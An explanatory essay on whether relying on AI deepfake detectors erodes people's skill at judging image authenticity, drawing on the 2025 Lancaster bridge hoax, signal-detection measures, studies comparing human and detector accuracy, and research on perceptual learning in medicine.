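# Does relying on AI verification erode human skill at judging authenticity?

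## What it would mean for the skill to erode

An authenticity judgement is a person's decision about whether an image or video is a genuine recording or whether somebody generated or altered it. People used to make these judgements by examining the image or video and asking where it came from. Many now leave part of the job to a chatbot or a detector, which is software that gives a verdict or score on whether content is AI-generated or manipulated. Research on automation in cockpits and hospitals has raised the worry that people get worse at tasks they hand over, which researchers call deskilling. Deskilling in authenticity judgement would matter because organisations that use detectors still rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes.

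The people who run railways are among those who make these judgements, and a fake picture can delay trains. On the night of 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire and the southern Lake District in north-west England. A picture then spread on social media that seemed to show severe damage to Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster. *U.K. Rail Disruptions After AI-Generated Image of Bridge Collapse Circulates* (Abo Marq, 2025) reports that Network Rail, which runs Britain's rail infrastructure, learned of the picture at 12:30 a.m. and stopped all services over the bridge while engineers inspected it. The bridge was undamaged. The closure lasted about an hour and a half, and *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (1News, 2025) reports that it delayed 32 passenger and freight services. The disruption could have been worse at a busier time,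 since the trains that run at that hour are mostly sleepers and freight.

Such a hoax takes very little work. According to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* (2025), a user can upload a photograph of a bridge to a current image editor, type an instruction to make it look as if it is falling down, and have the result in seconds. But nobody has publicly traced the Lancaster picture to its maker. Two weeks after the event, a note by the law firm CMS, *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), still described AI generation as suspected, while the government and most of the press treated it as fact.

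People checked the picture in different ways that night and the next day. Railway staff sent engineers, and a BBC reporter walked to the bridge. The BBC also ran the image through a chatbot and found signs of AI generation. Naomi Owusu, who heads a live-publishing company, later listed details a careful viewer might have noticed, and Abo Marq repeats them: unnaturally intense lighting, a hole in the foreground that did not fit the scene, and fallen stones that looked too fresh. A local might also have questioned the position of a nearby house and noticed that a metal fence was missing. Owusu thought none of these details proved anything alone. Anyone could see some of them, but spotting the others required knowing the place, so the skill involves both careful observation and prior knowledge.

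Abo Marq writes that Network Rail fell for the Lancaster hoax, but the transport minister gave Parliament a different account. In *Railways*, a written answer to a question about the incident, Hendy (2025) said that Network Rail treated the picture like any other unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a member of the public. Its teams caution or stop trains and send staff to inspect, and meanwhile they check driver reports, CCTV and structural monitoring. On this account, nobody needed to believe the picture. Wrongly dismissing a real collapse could put a train on a broken bridge, whereas wrongly acting on a fake one causes some delay, so a sensible organisation stops the trains even if it thinks the picture is probably false. The case is therefore a poor example of declining skill at spotting fakes, but it does show that a decision about an image depends both on how well people can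 tell fakes from genuine pictures and on how ready they are to act on a doubt.

### The software gives a verdict and a person reviews it

A detector typically gives each image a score, often between 0 and 1, that is higher the more closely the image resembles the synthetic ones in its training data. The maker or the user picks a threshold, and the interface labels every image that scores above it with a phrase such as "likely AI-generated". Neither the score nor the label necessarily gives the probability that the image is fake, because that also depends on how common fakes are among the images checked. In a hypothetical example, a detector flags 90% of fakes and 5% of genuine photographs, and 1% of images are fake. Out of 10,000 images, it would flag 90 fakes and 495 genuine photographs, so about 15% of the flagged images would be fake.

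So people have to review the flagged images, and ideally some of the unflagged ones. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) identify the professionals who do this work as intelligence analysts, journalists, content moderators and the trust-and-safety teams of online platforms. They report that detectors become less accurate once a platform has compressed or resized an image, which social media platforms do by default, and that a detector trained on one generator's output may miss the output of the next. They conclude that no detector verdict is sufficient on its own and that analysts end up deciding whether an image is authentic.

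Medicine has gone through a similar change, and most of the vocabulary for its side effects comes from there. The literature review *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift from making decisions to overseeing them, in which physicians validate the software's recommendations instead of diagnosing independently. A reviewer who mostly confirms verdicts makes fewer judgements from scratch, but the reviewer is useful precisely when the verdict is wrong and such a judgement is needed.

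### Four things that people call erosion

The claim that AI erodes the ability to judge images may mean that people accept wrong verdicts while using the tool, that they do worse as soon as it is gone, that they have lost some of the skill they once had, or that they never develop that much skill. Good evidence for one of these may be no evidence for another.

Accepting wrong verdicts is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated verdict, or the absence of one, instead of checking for oneself. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, distinguishes errors of omission, in which a clinician misses a problem because no alert appeared, from errors of commission, in which wrong advice displaces a correct independent judgement. The picture editor would make the first kind of error by printing a doctored photograph because the detector let it pass, and the second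 by dropping a photograph they had rightly judged genuine because the detector called it fake. Both can happen on an editor's first day with the software. The editor's skill may be unused but intact, and they might judge photographs as well as before the next morning with the detector switched off.

Doing worse without the tool is different from losing skill, and is often trivial. If a detector helps at all, people will score lower without it, just as most of us multiply more slowly without a calculator. The drop shows how much the tool contributes, but very little about what the person could do before using it.

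Deskilling is a decline in a person's unaided performance caused by relying on a tool. Unaided performance here means how well the person judges new items without AI help. Natali and colleagues trace the word to Harry Braverman's 1974 account of industrial work, in which managers broke jobs into standardised tasks that needed less expertise. They apply it to individual professionals, defining it as the loss of skills already acquired, usually because of reduced practice. A claim of deskilling is true only if the person had the skill, the skill declined, and the tool caused the decline, rather than age, fatigue, a change of caseload or harder material.

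Researchers even disagree about the direction of causation. Natali and colleagues found that some writers treat over-reliance on AI as a cause of deskilling, while others treat it as a result. Both could be true, in which case less practice would make the detector look more trustworthy by comparison, which would lead to still less practice. A single measurement of how much people rely on the tool cannot distinguish these possibilities.

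Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the task while the person was meant to be learning it. Natali and colleagues describe a related idea, "upskilling inhibition", which is the loss of opportunities to develop new or more advanced skills. Quinn (2026), in *AI In Dental Education*, applies the narrower concept of never-skilling to students. In Quinn's account, a never-skilled graduate may be fluent with AI and may have passed every AI-assisted exercise without ever forming the knowledge needed to work alone. Quinn places the responsibility on the programme that let the student advance.

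Nan Liu's team in Singapore suggests three ways this could happen, in a proposal that Cottingham reported on in July 2026 in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*. The learner may never have to reason towards an answer because the AI supplies it, may never find out when to trust the output and when to check it, or may lose the habit of monitoring their own thinking and noticing uncertainty. All three could plausibly happen to a young content moderator who has had a detector score beside every image since the first week of the job. According to Greengrass, nobody may notice, because good performance with assistance is an unreliable sign of learning. The effort that assistance removes can be what makes learning last.

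Never-skilling will also not show up in the most natural test, a study that follows experienced people and looks for a decline, because someone who never learned the skill has none to lose. A newsroom's average ability to judge pictures could fall over the years without any individual getting worse, as people who learned with detectors replace retiring colleagues who learned without them.

The medical literature also uses the term mis-skilling for learning the wrong lesson from wrong output. Somebody who sees a detector repeatedly flag heavily retouched portraits as AI-generated might come to believe that smooth skin means AI, and apply that rule when no detector is present. The person would then perform poorly on an unaided test, but more practice of the same kind would make the problem worse.

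These concepts are better developed than the evidence for them. The systematic part of the review by Natali and colleagues included 22 articles, all of them interview studies, reviews, essays or opinion pieces. Cottingham likewise found that few data exist and that reports often seem to contradict each other. The definitions of deskilling and never-skilling apply readily to images because they refer only to a task, a tool and a person, but the proposed mechanisms apply less easily. Greengrass is concerned with diagnostic reasoning and expressly excludes perceptual tasks considered apart from the reasoning they inform, and telling a generated face from a photographed one is largely a perceptual task.

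### Telling skill apart from leaning

Percentages of correct answers are the obvious way to measure unaided performance, and they can mislead badly. Psychologists who study detection tasks use a pair of measures that separate a person's ability from a person's inclination. Call it a hit when someone says "fake" to a fake image, and a false alarm when someone says "fake" to a genuine one. Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

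c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about 0.52 for 70%, about −0.52 for 30% and about −1.28 for 10%.

In the model behind the formulas, every image gives the viewer some impression of how fake it looks. The impression is stronger on average for fakes than for genuine photographs, but it varies within each group, forming two overlapping bell curves. The viewer sets a cut-off and calls anything above it "fake". The first measure, d′ (read "d-prime"), captures discrimination as the distance between the centres of the two curves, in units of their spread. It is zero for someone who cannot tell the difference at all. The second, c, captures response bias as the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the curves. With hits defined as above, a positive c means a leaning towards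 "real" and a negative c a leaning towards "fake".

Suppose a person starts with 70% hits and 30% false alarms and, after a year of working with a detector, has 50% hits and 10% false alarms when judging alone. This person now catches five fakes in ten instead of seven, but also wrongly calls only one genuine photograph in ten fake instead of three. If half of the test images are fake, accuracy is 70% both times. Discrimination has risen from about 1.05 (0.52 + 0.52) to 1.28 (0 + 1.28), so by this measure the person is slightly better at telling the two kinds of image apart, even though the drop in hits alone would suggest deskilling. Response bias has risen from 0 to 0.64, which means the person has become much more inclined to say "real".

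Under the standard formulas, a change in leaning alone does not quite explain this person's results. If only the cut-off had moved, bringing hits down to 50%, d′ would have stayed at 1.05 and false alarms would be about 15%, not 10%. However, the formulas assume that fakes and genuine photographs vary equally in how fake they look, and there is no strong reason to believe that, since fakes range from crude to nearly flawless. If fakes vary about 1.44 times as widely as genuine photographs in how fake they look, moving the cut-off alone turns 70% hits and 30% false alarms into 50% and 10%. A modest rise in d′ that comes with a large change in c is therefore weak evidence of improvement. Either way, the results show no sign of lost ability.

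Accuracy also stays at 70% only because of the particular mix of real and fake images. The same change in behaviour would raise accuracy from 70% to 86% if one image in ten were fake, and lower it to 54% if nine in ten were. A study that reports only accuracy can therefore show improvement, no change or decline in the same person, depending on the proportion of fakes.

Working with a detector might shift someone's leaning toward "real" or "fake" for ordinary reasons. If the software removes most fakes before a moderator sees them, nearly everything left is genuine, and the moderator is right to say "real" more often. The habit may then persist in a test where half the images are fake. Stakes matter too, and the railway controllers had good reason to act on a doubtful picture. Warnings and lessons can make people say "fake" more often. Kamali and colleagues note that several earlier training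 programmes raised the share of fakes people caught but also made them more suspicious of real images.

A shift in leaning can still do harm. An editor who must keep fakes out of the paper is worse off missing half of them instead of three in ten, even if d′ is unchanged. But the remedy is probably different from the remedy for lost skill. Someone who can no longer tell real from fake has to relearn how, while someone whose leaning has shifted may only need to be told to be more suspicious or shown how many fakes they are missing.

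### What earlier practice leaves behind

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) offers two quantities that separate how much a tool helps a person now from how using it has changed the person's own skill. Trattner designed them for people who check written claims with AI, but they require only new items with known right answers, so they suit images equally well.

The epistemic transfer effect, or ETE, is the difference that earlier AI-assisted practice makes to later unaided judgement of new items, against a named alternative. In a simplified form of Trattner's notation,

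ETE(a, k) = E[Y_later(a) − Y_later(k)]

Here Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a is earlier practice with AI, k is the activity it is compared with, and E is the average over people and test items. The later test must come after an interval, without AI help, and on items the person has not seen, since otherwise it might measure memory for particular answers. Trattner's full formula also fixes the length of the delay, how closely the new items resemble the practised ones, which non-AI aids people may use, and what tests they took in between. The rule about other aids is important for images because judging a picture by eye and judging it with a reverse image search are different skills, even though both are done without AI. The same person cannot have both a and k as their earlier experience, so an experimenter has to assign people to them at random and compare the groups.

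Tool-removal cost, or TRC, is the difference between performance with and without the tool at the same moment:

TRC(a) = E[Y_now(a, tool on) − Y_now(a, tool off)]

The history a is the same in both terms. All that differs is whether the tool is available now.

Trattner illustrates the TRC and ETE with made-up numbers. People who practised with AI later get 70% right without it, as do people who practised unaided, while people who did not practise get 60%. The TRC is 20 percentage points. The ETE is 0 compared with unaided practice and +10 points compared with no practice. Trattner would call the first ETE result "verification on loan", meaning that the tool helps a good deal while people have it, but afterwards they perform the same as people who practised without it. In this example, practising with AI taught people as much as practising alone, though someone who saw only the 20-point drop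 might conclude that AI had made them helpless.

Trattner warns that TRC measures neither dependence nor lost skill. It is easy to misread as skill loss, partly because of the word "cost", which Trattner keeps for continuity. Three hypothetical people illustrate the problem. Each works with a detector for a year and is then tested with and without it.

| Person | Unaided, a year ago | Unaided, now | With the detector, now | TRC now | Change in unaided performance |
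|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60% | 70% | 90% | 20 points | +10 points |
| Ben | 70% | 70% | 90% | 20 points | none |
| Carla | 80% | 70% | 90% | 20 points | −10 points |

Anna has improved, Ben has stayed the same and Carla has got worse, but all three have the same TRC because the formula leaves out last year's unaided score, which is where they differ. TRC can also rise when a person's skill hasn't changed. If the vendor releases a better detector and Ben now scores 95% with it, his TRC rises to 25 points. Nor does a small TRC rule out a loss of skill. If Carla's detector were so poor that she scored 70% with it as well as without it, her TRC would be zero, but her unaided score would still have fallen by ten points.

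ETE comes closer to capturing the worry about erosion, but does not fully capture it. Suppose beginners start at 60%, and reach 65% after practising with AI and 70% after practising unaided. The ETE against unaided practice is −5 points. The beginners gained less from practising with AI than they would have from practising unaided, and a claim of never-skilling among learners should rest on that comparison. But they still improved, and Trattner says explicitly that a negative ETE against unaided practice does not establish a decline from where people began.

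To show deskilling, a study needs an earlier unaided score from the same people, or from very similar people, that is comparable with the later one. Trattner cautions that a before-and-after difference on two sets of items of unknown relative difficulty measures neither learning nor loss. This problem is worse for images than for most material because generators keep improving. A moderator who scored 75% on the fakes of 2023 and 65% on the fakes of 2026 may have lost skill by relying on the detector, or may be just as skilled but facing better fakes. One partial solution is to split a single pool of images in two and have half of the participants see one part first and half the other, as Kamali and colleagues did in their training experiment. A study spanning several years also needs a comparison group that worked without a detector, because people can remain just as good at spotting malformed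 hands and still do worse once generators stop producing them.

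## What unaided people and detectors can each detect

People's unaided skill, the baseline for measuring any decline, depends heavily on the images they are shown. In recent experiments, untrained people distinguished real images from generated ones with 49% to about 85% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

### Still faces

People do worst on faces from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of generator in which one neural network produces images while another is trained to tell them from photographs. In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at the University of Florida asked 2,203 undergraduates to rate 200 faces each from 1 (fake) to 10 (real). Half the faces were photographs and half came from a GAN called StyleGAN2. The students recognised 67% of the real faces but only 31% of the fakes, so they were right 49% of the time. These rates give a d′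 of about −0.06 and a c of about 0.47, which means the students could not tell the two apart and leaned strongly towards "real".

The students even judged the fake faces to be real slightly more often than the real ones (69% against 67%), an effect psychologists call AI hyperrealism. The usual explanation is that a network trained on tens of thousands of photographs tends to produce typical faces, and people seem to treat typicality as a sign of authenticity. But the gap is small, and the full ratings put the students just above chance. On average, a student rated a randomly chosen real face above a randomly chosen fake 53% of the time. It is safer to conclude that they could barely tell the two apart than that they tended to get them backwards. The researchers had also removed fakes with visible warping, which made the test harder than a random sample of the generator's output would have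 been.

Hyperrealism does not seem to extend to every kind of generator. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) showed 172 people 20 real faces and 20 made by Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, which builds an image by gradually removing noise. Each face stayed on screen for 2.75 seconds. People were right 65.5% of the time, judging 74% of the real faces and 43% of the fakes to be real. They also rated the Firefly faces as slightly more distinctive than the real ones. This fits the typicality explanation, since people found the fakes neither unusually typical nor unusually real. The support is loose, though, because participants had first studied eight labelled faces and practised with feedback.

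The choice of pictures can matter even more than the type of generator. In a test used in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), 1,667 young adults correctly identified about 85% of both real and AI portraits. Roughly two-thirds of them reported a painting-like or artificial quality as a clue. For *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) deliberately chose 120 difficult images, with fakes from Midjourney, and 165 users were right 54% of the time.

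### Scenes and objects

Viewers have more to check in a photograph of a street or a kitchen than in a cropped face. In *Seeing is not always believing* (2023), people correctly identified 66.9% of real photographs and 55.8% of AI images. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) reports higher scores, 74% and 76%, even though generators had improved in the meantime. The scores probably rose because the researchers used different images. Accuracy on individual AI images in the 2025 experiment ranged from 32% to 99%, so the average is a poor guide to accuracy on any particular picture.

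Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, tested how well 192 people could tell real pictures from fake ones. Some pictures were original files, some had passed through social media and messaging apps two to six times, and some were scans or photographs of a print or screen. One group saw everyday scenes, and the other saw newsworthy subjects such as wars, disasters and political events. Everyone did one round, looked at a few labelled examples, and did another. Over both rounds, the everyday group was right 69% of the time but caught only 58% of the fakes. In the first round, before seeing the examples, it was right 65% of the time.

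The newsworthy pictures were harder to judge. In the first round, people caught 46% of the original fakes, compared with 65% for everyday scenes. Once the pictures had been through social media, people caught 23% of the fakes and wrongly rejected 21% of the genuine photographs, a d′ of about 0.08. The Lancaster bridge picture was of this kind, a disaster scene circulating online, so an ordinary viewer going by looks alone might have done little better than guess. When asked which way they leaned when unsure, 89% of this group answered "AI-generated". Their actual judgements leaned towards "genuine", so either they were seldom unsure or they misjudged their own habits.

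People score even lower on images from newer generators. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) showed 136 people a mix of real photographs and imitations from six generators. The images were typical of consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. People recognised 64% of the real photographs and 65% of the fakes. They caught 93% of the fakes from Qwen-Image-Plus but only 51% from Flux-2-Max and 48.5% from Gemini-3-Pro-Image.

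Tan and colleagues describe those last two results as indistinguishable from chance, but they are comparing them with 50%. The same people called only 36% of the real photographs fake, so they were noticeably more suspicious of Gemini's fakes than of real photographs. Their d′ was about 0.33, which is poor but above zero.

### Moving faces

In a second Florida experiment, 1,901 students watched 70 ten-second clips of people talking, half of them deepfakes in which software had altered real footage. They recognised 75% of the real clips and caught 50% of the fakes, an overall accuracy of 63%. *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility* (Josephs, Fosco and Oliva, 2024) used clips from an earlier release of the same collection. Its participants did better, catching 73% of the fakes and wrongly flagging 28% of the real clips, but unlike the Florida students,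 they learned after every answer whether they had been right.

*Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) tested 100 people on a standard benchmark of YouTube footage, where accuracy was 74%, and another 100 on home videos that volunteers shot on their phones, where it was 78%. The University of Florida's summary of its own study, *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans*, suggests that people pick up on small inconsistencies in movement, expression and timing. Most of this evidence concerns altered footage of real people. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025), a systematic review of 40 studies, found that almost all the visual fakes were face swaps or lip-syncs. Clips generated from scratch could be easier or harder to detect.

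| Material | Source | Fakes caught | Real items recognised | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN faces | Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | 31% | 67% | −0.06 |
| Diffusion faces | Ivory and colleagues | 57% | 74% | 0.85 |
| People and scenes, diffusion | *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* | 76% | 74% | 1.35 |
| Everyday scenes, original files | Li and colleagues | 65% | 82% | 1.28 |
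| Newsworthy scenes, original files | Li and colleagues | 46% | 84% | 0.91 |
| Photographs for disputes | Tan and colleagues | 65% | 64% | 0.76 |
| Video, no feedback | Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | 50% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Video, with feedback | Josephs and colleagues | 73% | 72% | 1.29 |

Ivory et al. and Josephs et al. calculated d′ for each person and averaged the results. The other values come from applying the formula to group averages, so comparisons between rows are rough.

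### Where detectors fail

A good detector easily beats people on clean images from older generators. The Florida team ran two detectors on its StyleGAN2 faces. A convolutional neural network, which had learned features of both real and fake images, got 97% right. The other looked for frequency patterns typical of fakes and got 79%, perhaps because it had learned too little about what real photographs look like.

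The team then ran two different detectors on its video clips, and they scored 49% and 39%. The better one flagged 83% of the fakes but also 86% of the real clips, so its flags did not help distinguish the two. The researchers intentionally used detectors that had not been trained on that collection, to see how existing tools handle unfamiliar material. The fakes differed from real footage only in the face, but the weaker detector examined the whole frame, most of which was unaltered. These results alone are weak evidence that people are better than detectors at identifying fake video.

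Postiglione and colleagues ran a broader test of 95 detectors, which averaged 61% on the benchmark and 54% on the home videos, well below people on both. Pooling all the detectors' scores gave 87% on the benchmark, close to the 89% from pooling people's. But on the home videos nearly every detector was close to chance, and pooling raised accuracy only to 61%, compared with 93% for people. Visual noise, colour balance and face scale affected the detectors more than they affected people, though all the measured features together explained only a small part of the errors.

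Detectors have similar trouble with still images outside the laboratory. Li and colleagues fine-tuned nearly all of their 17 detectors on part of the same dataset, then tested all 17 under the three conditions that their human participants faced. They also tested general chatbots that accept images. This table shows the share of fakes that some of these systems caught, alongside the human first-round results.

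| | Original file | After sharing | After scanning or re-photographing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 98% | 1% | 2% |
| DIRE | 90% | 90% | 1% |
| DRCT | 94% | 93% | 64% |
| AIDE | 79% | 75% | 76% |
| GPT-4o (chatbot) | 96% | 79% | 69% |
| People, everyday scenes | 65% | 47% | 42% |
| People, newsworthy scenes | 46% | 23% | 29% |

The collapses probably happen because many detectors rely on detail too fine for people to notice. *Human vs. AI* (2024) compared the regions that people marked as suspicious with the regions that most activated a detector, and found no significant overlap. People concentrated on recognisable objects, while the detector responded mainly to fine texture and edges. Platforms discard fine detail when they compress a picture, which can remove the evidence of generation. DIRE, which looks for traces of the denoising process in diffusion models, still works after compression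 but fails on a photograph of a screen, in which a real camera has recorded every pixel afresh. AIDE is more reliable under these changes because it also uses the content of the scene, but it wrongly flags about a fifth of genuine originals.

After images have been shared, SAFE passes 99% of the real ones and 99% of the fakes. This failure is especially awkward for a human reviewer because a detector that rarely flags anything looks reliable, which invites errors of omission, where the reviewer misses a fake because the detector didn't flag it.

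New generators are a separate problem, since each may leave traces that a detector has not been trained to recognize. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026) notes that most test collections still consist of images from early generators, which makes detectors look better than they are. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compares twelve detectors, some of them retrained versions of others, on 33 generators. The off-the-shelf version of the B-Free detector scored about 99% on Stable Diffusion images, 72% on those from GPT-Image-2 and 60% on those from GPT-Image-1.5. None of the twelve scored above 77% on GPT-Image-2. But B-Free scored 93% on Nano Banana Pro, another recent generator, so an existing detector can still work well on some new generators.

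Tan and colleagues gave their photographs to four chatbots from late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. In 800 judgements of real photographs, the chatbots never called one fake. They caught 44% of the fakes overall, but only 6% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. An answer of "fake" from one of these chatbots was therefore strong evidence that a picture was fake, but an answer of "real" was almost no evidence that it hadn't come from one of the best generators.

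Models do better on some tests with faces. In *Beyond Generation* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 97.9% on faces from Flux.2 Pro when shown a real and a generated face side by side. In Tan and colleagues' test, the models caught only 20% of fakes from the related Flux-2-Max, so success with one subject and format may not carry over to another. According to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, frontier models now beat young adults on portraits too, but the models' confidence is a poorer guide to whether they are right than the young adults' confidence is.

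### Laboratory tests and ordinary browsing

Nearly all these experiments warned people about fakes, and most made half of the items fake. Someone scrolling through a feed gets no such warning and sees fewer fakes. Josephs and colleagues tried to measure the difference this makes by varying one condition at a time, with about 180 people in each. When only a fifth of the clips were fake, people caught 55% of the fakes instead of 73%. Their ability to tell real from fake (d′) hardly changed, but they wanted stronger evidence before saying "fake". That ability did fall when people saw only two seconds of a clip, saw a degraded picture or had to do a counting task at the same time, and they caught between 65% and 67% of the fakes.

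Even these participants knew they were looking for fakes. Ivory and colleagues point out that people normally assume things are authentic until something makes them suspicious, so results from participants who know there may be fakes probably overstate how many people would notice one unprompted.

Participants in laboratory studies also lack some of the best evidence. Li and colleagues' participants had no internet access, and Tan and colleagues' could not zoom in. Nobody could ask who had taken a picture or whether anyone else had photographed the same event. In Lancaster, people could draw on local knowledge and go to look at the bridge. So the scores probably overestimate what people notice in passing and underestimate what they can establish by checking.

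### Do people at chance have nothing to lose?

Untrained viewers generally can't tell GAN faces from real ones, so relying on a detector would erode little or no skill. There were exceptions among the Florida students, however. On the measure for which the average was 53%, the best student scored 92%, and someone guessing on 200 faces would be very unlikely to score above 65%. If training can improve people who perform at chance, relying on a detector could also cause never-skilling, in which they never develop the ability.

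For most other material, people do have some skill to lose. They reach a d′ of around 1.3 on everyday scenes and in some of the video tests. A person at that level with no bias toward answering "real" or "fake" is right about 74% of the time, and halving their d′ would lower their accuracy to about 63%. The objection is stronger for the newest generators, where d′ may be only a third of a point, and it could apply more widely as generators improve.

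It also treats untrained volunteers as representative of everyone, although professional reviewers have seen far more of this material. *Human vs. AI* reports that people with more experience of viewing and making AI images tended to be better at spotting them, though people who are good at spotting them may also be more drawn to such images. Much of a professional's judgement also concerns where a picture came from and whether it fits other evidence. The low scores do not measure that ability, and a more realistic generator does not directly reduce it.

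Even a modest skill can be worth keeping if people and detectors make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that human and chatbot errors were largely uncorrelated, whereas the four chatbots tended to fail on the same images. In Postiglione and colleagues' experiments, the pooled people and the pooled detectors were never both confidently wrong about the same video. Combining the two groups' judgments raised accuracy on the benchmark to 94%. On the home videos, it did not improve on the 93% that people reached alone, but it removed their few confident errors. Those people judged the videos without seeing the detectors' verdicts, so a reviewer who reads the verdict first may not provide the same independent check.

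## How visual judgement is learned and how it fades

If relying on a detector weakens people's judgement of images, it probably does so by changing how they practise. Perceptual learning is a lasting improvement, produced by practice, in what a person can see or tell apart. Most of the useful experiments come from medicine, where looking for a small abnormality in a cluttered image is rather like looking for signs that an image is AI-generated. The comparison is limited because fake images change with every new generator, while a broken hip looks much the same from one decade to the next.

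### Learning to see a difference

Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, taught students with no medical training to spot hip fractures on X-rays without giving them any rules. Students who took a test beforehand were right 56% of the time, barely better than guessing. In training, students pressed a key for "fracture" or "no fracture" for each X-ray and immediately found out whether they were right. After a mistake, they saw the X-ray again, with arrows pointing to any fracture. Half of the X-rays showed a fracture, and these were mixed in with the healthy ones.

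Committing to an answer forces the student to rely on something in the image, even if only a vague impression. Contrasting examples help the student separate the signs of a broken hip from ordinary variation between patients. Feedback then shows whether the student relied on the right thing. Over hundreds of X-rays, the student gives more weight to the features that distinguish broken hips from intact ones and less to the rest. Chen and colleagues describe this as later stages of the visual system reweighting the output of earlier ones. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that most computational models of perceptual learning are neural networks, because their small, repeated adjustments match the slow pace of human learning.

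People often cannot say what they have learned. Most of us can tell a man's face from a woman's by combining many cues, such as the distances between features and the contrast between lips and skin, each of which is unreliable alone. Someone learning to spot generated portraits might likewise start to rely less on smooth skin and more on how the hair meets the background, perhaps without noticing the change.

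Chen and colleagues estimate that the top five students would read X-rays as accurately as board-certified radiologists after practice on about 1,100 images, or 52 minutes. But the average student did not match junior radiologists after 1,280 practice trials. The study compared the students with only five certified radiologists and did not test whether the skill lasted.

The choice of examples also mattered. Students who practised only on the harder X-rays did more trials than students who practised on a random selection, but did worse afterwards. Chen and colleagues suggest that the harder set was unrepresentative of the X-rays in the test. Seeing examples side by side may also help, as Jacoby, Massey and Kellman found with ten types of skin lesion in *Comparison Training Improves Perceptual Learning of Skin Cancer Diagnoses*. But *Online self-study of chest X-rays* (2016) reports that mixing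 different diagnoses during practice worked no better than practising them one at a time, possibly because the lessons beforehand had already stressed the contrasts between them.

A smaller experiment included a test six months later. *A behavioral training protocol using visual perceptual learning* (Frank, Qi and colleagues, 2021) describes training people with no medical background to find one of two signs of breast cancer in mammograms, either calcifications (tight clusters of white specks) or distortions (lines that radiate from a point). Participants did three sessions of 50 mammograms on separate days. After each answer they learned whether they were right and saw the mammogram again with any lesion circled. The tests before and after training each used 40 new mammograms, most of them normal, and gave no feedback.

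The 12 people who trained on distortions found an average of 1.9 lesions before training and 4.3 after, while their false alarms fell from 6.0 to 2.1. The 12 who trained on calcifications improved from 2.8 lesions to 4.6, and their false alarms fell from 1.8 to 0.9. If people had only become more willing to report a lesion, false alarms would have risen too, so they had become better at telling the mammograms apart. Nine people from each group returned for a test six months later. The calcification group showed no significant loss, and the distortion group had kept part of its gain. However, everyone reread the instructions before that test, so it measured what people retain with a short refresher.

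Other participants did the same practice without feedback and did not improve significantly. Learning whether each answer was right was enough to improve on calcifications but not on distortions, which are visually more complex. Only people who were also shown the lesion's location kept their gains for six months. This is discouraging for content moderators, who may judge thousands of images without finding out which were fake.

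### Short courses in comparing faces

Passport officers and police staff often have to decide whether two photographs show the same person, and their employers send them on courses to improve. Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, reviewed eleven of these courses and tested four. All eleven taught facial anatomy and feature-by-feature comparison.

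Two online courses in comparing faces that took about an hour produced no improvement among 60 students on any of three tests. A half-day course, taught in person to 204 staff of an Australian government agency, did no better. Yet 93% of those staff believed it had made them more accurate, while 31% of a comparison group that took a course on resolving conflicts believed they had improved at comparing faces.

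The fourth course, for a British police service, lasted three days. Its 32 trainees improved slightly on a standard test that pairs studio photographs taken on the same day. They did not improve on pairs typical of their casework, such as a mugshot and a CCTV still. After the course they got 72% of those right, while a comparison group of students got 71%. Towler and colleagues suggest that the poorer images may have lacked the detail the course had taught trainees to examine. Courses on generated images could have the same problem with compressed pictures from social media.

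All the courses included exercises with feedback, so a lack of feedback does not explain these failures. The courses may have offered too few examples or spent too much time on naming features. Towler and colleagues also cite several studies in which staff who make many quick comparisons, as at border control, got no better with years of service. Forensic examiners, who compare faces slowly and in detail, do outperform novices. Their long mentoring may explain this, but they may also have been more talented or motivated to begin with.

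Matching two faces is a different task from judging whether a face is real, but these results give reason to doubt that a course, years on the job or confidence is good evidence that a newsroom's picture editors have much skill to lose.

### What remains after practice

People can do well during practice and retain little. Beeler, Ziegler and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of procedural and conceptual knowledge on visual learning*, taught 115 medical students a checklist for recognising melanoma, a skin cancer. Some also learned why each item is a warning sign. Straight after training, they scored 75% on images they had practised with, against 69% for the others. But they had no significant advantage on new images, and on a later test they had none on the practised images either.

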